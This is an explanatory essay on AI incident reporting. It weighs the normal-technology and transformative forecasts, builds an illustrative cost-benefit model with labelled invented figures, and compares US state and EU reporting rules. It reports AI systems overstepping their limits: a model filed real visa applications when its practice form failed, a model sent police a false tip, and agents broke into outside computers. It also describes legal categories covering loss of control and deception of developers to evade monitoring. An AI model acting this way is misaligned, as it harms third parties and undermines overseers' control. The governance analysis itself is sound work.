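# AI incident reporting: whether it pays off if AI stays a normal technology and if it becomes transformative

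## What AI incident reporting is, and the two forecasts it has to serve

AI incident reporting means telling an authority about events in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm, or recording them in a shared database. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had similar reporting systems. Governments began extending them to AI in 2023, when China ordered providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the state. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report certain serious events.

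Many AI failures are mundane. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. (General-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks.) The deletion was a harm event because the company lost something.

A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was testing a model by having it fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems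 had stayed secure. Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself and made it public in October. The White House's AI task force then told developers that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and assigned a senior defence official to design a process for this.

### From hazard to harm event

Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. It becomes a situation, which they describe as an incident waiting to happen, once the system operates in an environment where that harm could occur. The third stage is a near miss, in which something usually outside the system's control prevents the damage. In their example, a model makes a political deepfake for a user, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads. The last stage is a harm event, such as attackers deploying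 a cyberweapon that an AI system wrote for them.

The visa episode fits this scheme well. The hazard was a model that would look for another way to finish its task when the intended one failed. Running that model with access to live websites produced the situation, and the first submission was the near miss. If an official had acted on one of the applications, these events could have ended in a harm event.

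Safety researchers value near misses because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Counting only harm discards most of the evidence about how a system fails. Wei and Heim therefore use "incident" for both harm events and near misses, but that usage is far from universal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm, and the laws define narrower classes. The paper also finds no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses.

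A reporting regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine who reports what to whom and what happens next. Whoever sets one up has to decide more than how to define an incident. Wei and Heim derived seven dimensions on which regimes differ from the literature on nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, dams and pesticides.

| Dimension | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|
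| Policy goal | Learning from events, or holding someone accountable for them |
| Actors | Who submits reports (users, victims, employees, companies, third parties) and who receives them |
| Type of incident | Safety (injury or damage), rights (such as civil liberties), or security (an outsider exploits a weakness in the system) |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events |
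| Enforcement | Mandatory by law, or voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (only some people know who reported) or anonymous |
| Action afterwards | Sharing information, disclosing it publicly, auditing, or regulatory action |

### Learning, accountability and the news

The choice of goal constrains most of the other choices. If the goal is to learn how to prevent the next event, the regime needs candid accounts from the people closest to the last one. US aviation gets them by having pilots and other staff report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. A regime for accountability imposes penalties or corrections, and it can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft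 by about 10%, possibly because firms became more careful.

Wei and Heim say that regimes rarely pursue both goals because the goals require conflicting designs. A company that expects a fine for what it reveals will volunteer little. They suggest running separate systems side by side. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes a compatible recommendation in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports for events that the mandate misses, and a channel for the public and journalists. Each kind of reporting has gaps on its own. In healthcare, for instance, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

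All of these channels depend on someone who knows about the event coming forward. The best-known AI incident collections instead draw largely on the press. The AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, features incident 1697, in which a former California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The attached headline is about his guilty plea. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to search the web for media reports and classify them. One of its entries, *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of research into missing safeguards and is not about any single event.

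Databases built on news reports are cheap and open to everyone, and the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. But journalists can only write about events they hear of. The visa applications began in May and became public in October, when Anthropic disclosed them, so a database built on news could hardly have listed them sooner. News articles also seldom contain the technical detail an engineer would need to prevent a repetition.

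### Two forecasts

The incidents that a reporting regime most needs to catch depend partly on how AI develops, and people who recommend reporting disagree deeply about that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out one view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet. Somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it, and each step can only happen so fast. Electric dynamos barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, with people and organisations staying in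 control.

This is a forecast of big changes at a manageable pace. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In their original essay, they give most weight to dangers that come from people using AI for their own ends, including entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that the true risk may be zero, and that further research could settle whether it is.

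The transformative forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which also appeared in April 2025. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will begin to improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop. The resulting models would be so capable that past patterns of adoption would be a poor guide. Progress would remain continuous but become extremely fast.

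In its reply, the group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying prediction tools, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. The adopters that matter most in the scenario are governments, armed forces and AI companies, and the companies can use a new model in their own research with few constraints. The group also rejects labelling some risks speculative and then giving them less priority.

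Both positions have developed. By November 2025 the three *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates for "strong AGI" to 2030, 2033 and 2035. The term refers to systems that do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and named self-improving AI as a possible one. The camps more or less agree that such a discontinuity would separate their two worlds, but they differ on how likely it is and how soon it could come.

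The most important disagreement for incident reporting is about where AI's risks arise. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that they arise mainly from deployment, when people put systems to use in the world. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the decisive events happen inside a few companies, during internal use, possibly before the public has seen the model.

### An agreement without a design

The claim that reporting pays off either way goes back to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Its authors doubt that anyone can attach meaningful probabilities to AI catastrophe. They look instead for "no regret" policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Among the interventions that would help "regardless of the future of AI" they list adverse event reporting requirements, next to early warning systems and whistleblower protections. ("Adverse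 event" is the medical term for harm that follows a treatment.)

Seven months later, the other camp endorsed something similar in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025. The essay grew out of a workshop where some of its authors had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near term. All of them endorse "transparency, auditing, and reporting", but under that heading they mostly describe things other than incident reporting: disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, and reports in which developers explain why they believe their systems are safe.

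The paper discusses incidents later, in a passage on the danger of rapid AI progress in secret. It says information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly from the companies. Its firmest joint statement about incidents is therefore tied to the transformative scenario, although it adds that openness helps under a variety of worldviews.

Both forecasts recommend incident reporting, but for different purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and they say the existing databases reflect the press's biased selection. Reports would give them a fuller record of how deployed systems fail and a basis for making society more resilient. *AI 2027* recommends reporting so that outsiders know what is happening inside the leading companies while there is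 still time to intervene.

These uses could lead to quite different reporting regimes. If harm from AI is widespread and varied, the best model may be pesticide reporting, an example Wei and Heim take from agriculture, in which farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, state governments and several federal agencies all pass on reports of harm. Much of the value is in the totals, and a report that arrives a month late is still useful. If the danger is concentrated in a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, nuclear power looks like a closer match, because it has few sites and even events that hurt nobody get close attention. Speed would matter a great deal, and so would access to facts that a company would rather keep private.

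People with different concerns can also need different facts about the same event. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community largely saw the break-ins as a crisis in alignment, the effort to make systems act as their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A cybersecurity specialist trying to prevent another break-in would ask what route the agents took and what permissions they held. Someone worried about alignment would also want the agents' training history and records of their reasoning.

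*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI incident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that existing rules do not reliably ensure that incidents are reported, independently investigated or learned from. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to the focus on frontier developers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers might not know of such an attack, and so might not report it.

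Articles on AI incident reporting often endorse it without settling how it should be designed. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 of them and found that only three addressed all seven design dimensions, while 18 did not discuss whether reporting should be mandatory. Wei and Heim did not carry out a full cost-benefit analysis either, and they acknowledge that other measures might achieve learning or accountability better. A no-regret policy has to be worth having whether AI stays a normal technology or becomes transformative, and "incident reporting" is too vague a description to judge by that standard. The question is whether one regime can provide both the broad record of everyday failures and the early view into the leading companies, or whether each forecast requires its own regime.

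## How to judge a reporting regime when forecasts disagree

A reporting regime can pay for itself by stopping everyday failures from recurring, or by giving warning of a catastrophe. One formula covers both:

**Yearly net value = capture rate × (repeat harm avoidable at full capture + expected catastrophe loss × share of catastrophes with a reportable precursor × chance that a warning is acted on) − cost**

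The capture rate is the share of relevant events that people report. It multiplies everything in the brackets because people can't learn from events they never hear about. Repeat harm is damage that follows a known pattern, such as a second company losing its code to the same fault as the first. The formula includes only the repeat harm that full reporting would let people prevent, because some would happen however much people knew.

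The rest of the bracket concerns catastrophe. The expected loss is the damage a catastrophe would do multiplied by its probability in a given year. A precursor is a harm event or near miss that shares part of its causal path with a possible catastrophe, and it helps only if the rules make it reportable. "Acted on" means that someone responds in time and prevents the disaster. Cost covers what companies and governments spend on the regime.

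### An invented regime

Every figure in this example is invented. A regime costs $50m a year. AI causes $2bn of repeat harm a year, and full reporting would prevent 5% of it, or $100m. The regime captures half of all events, so it prevents $50m of harm, which equals its cost.

A catastrophe that would cost $1tn and has a 1% chance of happening each year adds $10bn a year to the expected loss. If 30% of such catastrophes have a reportable precursor and people act on 10% of the warnings, a regime that captures every precursor would save $300m a year, and one that captures half would save $150m.

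For the normal-technology forecast, the example leaves out the catastrophe. This is a harsher test than the forecast requires, since Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about terrorism and cyberattacks, but it shows whether the regime is worthwhile without the warning term.

| Version of the regime | Normal-technology forecast | Transformative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $0 | +$150m |
| Capture rate halved to 0.25 | −$25m | +$50m |
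| Near misses not reportable | $0 | $0 |

Each percentage point of capture is worth $1m a year under the normal-technology forecast and $4m a year under the transformative one. The last row assumes that every precursor is a near miss and that all the everyday savings come from harm events. Under these assumptions, dropping near misses reduces the warning term to zero, but a designer who expects AI to stay normal would see no change in the total.

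The formula makes two important simplifications. It uses one capture rate, though a regime might receive reports of most chatbot complaints and miss most incidents during a developer's internal use. It also assumes each catastrophe has only one chance to be noticed. If a catastrophe had three independent precursors, a regime that captured half of such events would capture at least one 87.5% of the time.

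### Expected value, regret and robustness

The low-capture regime loses $25m under one forecast and gains $50m under the other, so whether a government should adopt it depends on the decision rule.

The regime's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. The regime is worth having by this measure if the transformative forecast has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

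Climate economists often work without such probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, describes methods for "deep uncertainty", where nobody can assign a probability distribution. One method is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best available result. Adopting the low-capture regime has a regret of $25m if AI stays normal, while refusing it has a regret of $50m if AI proves transformative. Adoption has the smaller maximum regret, so this rule favours the regime.

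Narayanan and Kapoor judge "no regret" policies by their robustness. Under a strict reading, a reporting regime fails this test if it loses $25m in just one of the two futures.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) offers a compromise between expected value and regret. It compares climate policies across 100 model structures. It averages over uncertain parameters within each structure, but not across structures, and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A regulator could likewise average over plausible capture rates within each AI forecast, then choose the reporting regime with the smallest maximum regret across forecasts. The paper calls the chosen policy the most robust, but this standard is weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor's because the policy can still lose money in some futures.

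Judging by regret also has weaknesses. With two options and two forecasts, it always picks the option that expected value would pick at even odds, so it weights the forecasts equally even though nobody chose that weighting. The answer also depends on how much damage the scenario assumes a catastrophe would do. Raising that figure from $1tn to $10tn raises the regret of having no regime from $50m to $725m. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to the claim that too little preparation is worse than too much. They warn that the claim, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precautionary spending, while the downsides of excess caution are diffuse and easy to overlook.

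Strict robustness errs in the other direction, since it can rule out a policy with a huge gain under one forecast because of a tiny loss under the other. Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply it that strictly. Their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay also recommends "cautiously" promoting competition and open model releases, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

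Better design can make the choice of rule irrelevant. At a capture rate of 0.5, the regime does not lose money under any forecast and may gain $150m, so all three rules accept it. Even someone who gives catastrophe no chance should be willing to pay up to $25m a year to raise the capture rate from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Can anyone supply the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think expected-value calculations are hopeless for AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is induction from similar events, as when an insurer sets prices from accident records, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Another is deduction from a reliable model. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts,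 but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a forecasting tournament in late 2022 whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist at 0.38%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the risk estimates of a "concerned" group and a "skeptical" one differed by a factor of 250. Dividing the example's $150m warning term by 250 leaves $600,000.

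We can't easily tell from track records which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

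A reader commenting on the essay argues that if forecasts are this unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader accepts their call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wants those policies to also help if the risk is high.

A government's choice implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. A government that rejects the low-capture regime as not worth the money is acting as if the transformative forecast had less than one chance in three of being right, without having to defend that number.

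This reply is right about choices in general, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. They object to governments restricting freedom based on probabilities they can't justify to the people affected, though they accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities. In a 2026 response to the writer Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say a government needs stronger justification when it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. These conditions apply only weakly to an ordinary reporting law. It is compulsory, but it doesn't stop anyone from releasing a model, and it needs much less justification than a licensing system.

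Lohn suggests asking experts to put numbers on how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. One expert might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Both could state a probability of 25%, because a quarter of the evidence each has points towards catastrophe. But the second expert has hardly any evidence, so their answer is mostly a reason to collect more.

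### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis avoids part of the dispute. The analyst calculates how large an unknown benefit would have to be to cover the cost, then leaves others to judge whether a benefit of that size is believable.

The low-capture regime falls $25m short of breaking even under the normal-technology forecast. If the example's other figures hold, a yearly chance of 1 in 300 (about 0.33%) of the trillion-dollar catastrophe would make up that shortfall. Two people who put the chance at 0.5% and 5% can therefore both support the regime, despite their tenfold disagreement. Someone who puts it at 0.01% will oppose the regime, but all three can see that they disagree about the chance of the catastrophe.

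The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) considered break-even analysis for a proposed reporting rule. Its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would make organisations in critical sectors report substantial cyber incidents. CISA estimated the cost at $244.6m a year and put no monetary value on the benefits. It noted that its parent department had used break-even analysis for rules aimed at terrorist attacks and other very rare disasters, and asked the public whether the method would suit this rule.

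CISA didn't finish the calculation, but it published enough figures for a rough one. A typical cyber incident in the data it used cost $266,000, so the rule would have to prevent about 920 a year to break even. An incident at the 95th percentile cost $52m, so preventing five a year would be enough. CISA considered using the larger figure because the rule covers only substantial incidents. The case for the rule therefore depends heavily on which incidents it catches and helps prevent. The law gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, but Mascellino (2026) reported in November, in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, that the mandate was still awaiting White House review.

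The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom CISA quotes, calls this kind of result a conditional justification. It makes the assumptions explicit, so people can test and revisit them, but it works less well when several unknowns are multiplied together. Under the transformative forecast, if people acted on only 3.3% of warnings instead of 10%, the low-capture regime would still break even. The same would be true if only 10% of catastrophes had reportable precursors instead of 30%. If both shortfalls occurred together, the regime would lose about $17m a year.

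### What it is worth to learn which forecast is right

Information is valuable when it could change a decision. Someone who gives the two forecasts even odds would expect the low-capture regime to gain $12.5m a year. If they could find out which forecast was right before deciding, they would adopt the regime only in the transformative case and expect to gain $25m a year, so finding out is worth $12.5m a year. Finding out is worth nothing for the version that captures half of events, because they would adopt that version whichever forecast was right.

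The bigger gains from incident reporting come from improving other decisions, a benefit the net-value formula leaves out. Imagine a safety requirement that costs $1bn a year and prevents $3bn of expected loss a year, but only if AI is transformative. For someone who gives that forecast one chance in three, the requirement's expected benefit equals its cost. Knowing in advance whether AI will be transformative would be worth about $667m a year, because they could impose the requirement only if it was needed. If incident reports had a one-in-ten chance of settling that question and otherwise provided no evidence on it, they would still be worth about $67m a year, more than the hypothetical regime costs.

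Sarma and colleagues similarly argue for better forecasting, mainly because it would help governments see when to change course. They distinguish investments that make sense on any timeline, such as technical expertise in government and ways of tracking AI's capabilities, from policies that depend on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. A reporting regime can contain both. Staff who understand the reports would be useful on any timeline, while very short deadlines for reporting events during internal use are easier to defend if transformative AI is close.

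Sarma and colleagues also name developments that should make governments revisit their plans. Two would undermine the assumptions behind longer timelines: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Frontier developers are best placed to measure how much of AI research is automated, but competition makes them reluctant to share the result. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to these developments, because AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without much change in policy.

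### What the formula leaves out

Some harms are hard to express in money. When a faulty system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the formula can include the lost payments but not the unfair treatment or the months of being disbelieved. The social harms that most worry Narayanan and Kapoor, such as mass surveillance, are even harder to price. A designer who counts only dollars will therefore undervalue reporting most under the normal-technology forecast. The downsides of a reporting regime can also be hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how to quantify the harm done when a government restricts people's freedom for reasons they could reasonably reject.

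This analysis also leaves out trust. Companies may report more the following year if they see the regulator use reports fairly, and less if they see reports leak, so the share of incidents reported can rise or fall over time.

A regime can also do harm by giving false reassurance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of a serious precursor in a given year is 80% if the transformative forecast is right and 20% if it is wrong. A regulator starts the year thinking the forecast is as likely to be right as wrong, and receives no reports. If the regime captures every precursor, the regulator should lower the forecast's probability to 20%. If it captures half, the probability should fall only to 40%. If it captures a tenth, the probability should fall to 48%, because the lack of reports is almost no evidence. A regulator who believes the capture rate is high when it is a tenth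 will relax without good reason, and might have been more careful with no reporting regime.

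## Deciding which events must be reported

Measuring a capture rate requires first deciding which events people ought to report. The law does this through a reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before a report is legally required. Setting the threshold involves several separate choices, and a choice that suits one forecast can be wasteful or useless under the other.

### Severity and near misses

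The most obvious choice is how much harm an event has to do before it must be reported. The normal-technology forecast gives a good reason to set this threshold low, because many of the harms it predicts are individually small. A national regulator will hardly care if software wrongly rejects one job application, but ten thousand wrongful rejections by the same product would matter, and the pattern only appears if someone records the individual cases. The drawback of a low threshold is that AI products constantly make minor mistakes, and a regulator could not read a report on each one.

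If AI becomes transformative, the damage an event did is a poor guide to its importance. A government needs to hear about events that hurt nobody but could have led to something much worse, and recognising them takes judgement. A high reporting threshold still has an advantage, because a few experts watching a few companies will react faster to ten alarming reports a year than to ten thousand ambiguous ones.

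How far to lower the threshold to include near misses depends on that trade-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of catastrophes are preceded by an event that must be reported under a narrow rule, and 30% under a wider rule that includes near misses. If people act on 10% of warnings under the narrow rule, the wider rule leads to action before more catastrophes as long as they act on more than about 1.7% of its warnings. The extra reports would have to distract the regulator very badly to cancel the gain.

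If AI stays a normal technology, reporting near misses is helpful but less essential. Near misses reveal faults early, but a common fault will cause harm soon enough and be noticed then. They are also hard to define for AI. Air traffic controllers can use the distance between two aircraft, but AI has no equivalent measure. A chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon could be a near miss or the product working normally.

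### Internal use

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to arise mainly in deployment, so a regime designer who shares their forecast has less reason to require reports about developers' internal use. There is still some reason to, because the model that filed visa applications with the State Department was only being tested. Under the transformative forecast, a regime that ignores internal use would miss the events that matter most.

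The main objection to covering internal use is that developers run many tests to provoke bad behaviour. If the law required companies to report every alarming test result, they would have a reason to test less. Drafters can avoid this by exempting behaviour that testers set out to provoke, while still covering anything a model does unprompted during training, testing or daily work.

### Who reports, how soon and what

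If harm is widespread, the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI often see it first, so a duty that covers only developers will miss much of what they see. If danger is concentrated in a few companies, a duty on frontier developers imposes little burden and covers most of the relevant facts. But it would miss attackers who run freely available models on their own machines, as Matias and Zhang objected.

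The two forecasts also favour different deadlines, because reports used for statistics can be filed once the facts are established, while reports meant to prompt an intervention are needed sooner. Drafters can meet both needs by requiring a short first report and a full one later. Fischer and Presta describe a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its investigation was complete.

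When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer. A three-day deadline running from discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notification. Most of the delay came before the company detected the tip, and a law can reduce that part only by requiring developers to monitor their models.

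The contents of a report also depend on whether it is meant for compiling totals or for early warning. Totals require standard fields that analysts can compare, such as the product, the type of harm and the sector. Early warning requires technical records that show why a model acted as it did, which companies may delete unless they are required to keep them. GovAI therefore recommends that regulators specify which data frontier developers must preserve, and that they require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent that took it.

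### The rules as they stand in December 2026

California is the only US state whose reporting law for frontier developers is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework.

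The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to Article 55, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports to whom | What makes a report due | Deadline |
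|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Any of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four categories | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger |
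| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The same four categories | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Start date 2 August 2026, but little to apply to yet | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
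| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A "serious incident", as above | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Companies that signed its safety chapter, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for deaths; 15 for other serious harm |

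### Four categories in three states

The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, in wording that matches New York's. California's reporting law, which came first, has essentially the same list:

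1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

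These laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

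The first three categories all require harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fit the first category. That is a large gap under the transformative forecast, since such a theft is one of the turning points in the *AI 2027* scenario. California's legislators narrowed the list deliberately. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The state's whistleblower law, as reproduced by FindLaw, has a slightly wider version of the first category that also counts damage to property.

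Only the fourth category can cover a precursor that harmed nobody, and it has several conditions. An agent that openly ignored a restriction would not qualify, however dangerous its actions, because it deceived no one. The developer also has to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the laws do not define. The exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so the category could still cover a model that deceived its developer during a test of its programming skills.

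The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so an event must belong to one of the four categories to be covered. An event that nearly killed someone but fits none of them does not have to be reported at all.

All three laws cover internal use, at least formally. California's form must include whether an incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model", according to the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack. But internal incidents have to meet the same four definitions as public ones. A model partway through its training may also fall outside the law until its training compute passes 10^26 operations.

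The states also require a second kind of report, which covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500m, must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every three months. The summaries describe harms a company thinks could happen, and it doesn't have to list incidents that have already occurred.

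The incident reports can be very short. Apart from the internal-use question, California's form has to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, but the reporting sections do not require one. This weakens the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, because a company could meet them with a few sentences and never supply the full account.

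California's deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident, so a company might argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. New York's deadline runs from when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred (RAISE Act, New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois uses the same rule, and in both states a slow investigation is a much weaker excuse for reporting late.

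Companies that only use a frontier model have no duty under these laws. Smaller frontier developers must report, but the fines in New York and Illinois apply only to large ones. According to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, New York exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. In California, members of the public can also submit reports, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but the state must review only the developers' reports.

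### What Europe's postponement changed

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal delayed three sections of Chapter III of the AI Act, which classify systems as high-risk and set out what their providers must do. Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents, is in Chapter IX, so the proposal's wording left that article's start date at 2 August 2026.

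The postponement weakens Article 73 for now, because providers have to report only incidents involving high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is therefore best compared with other regimes as a design for the future. It will be the closest match to what is needed if the normal-technology forecast is right, because it covers ordinary products and counts harm to a single person. It also covers breaches of fundamental rights, which the American definitions leave out. Companies and public bodies that use a high-risk system will have to tell the provider about serious incidents, so reports will not depend entirely on what developers notice.

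The postponement does not affect Article 55. Its reporting duty covers models trained with less computation than the state laws require, because the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. But it uses Article 73's definition of a serious incident, which was written for products and suits general-purpose models badly. The definition excludes precursors that cause no harm. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

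It is also unclear whether incidents during internal use must be reported. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't apply to an incident involving an unreleased model. Tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions are an exception, and serious incidents during them must be reported.

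The Code of Practice asks for much more detail than the American forms. Its signatories should describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and explain their response. They should send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. A company reporting a serious incident should also mention related patterns it has found, which can include data on near misses, but the Code does not ask for reports on near misses alone.

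### The US federal government

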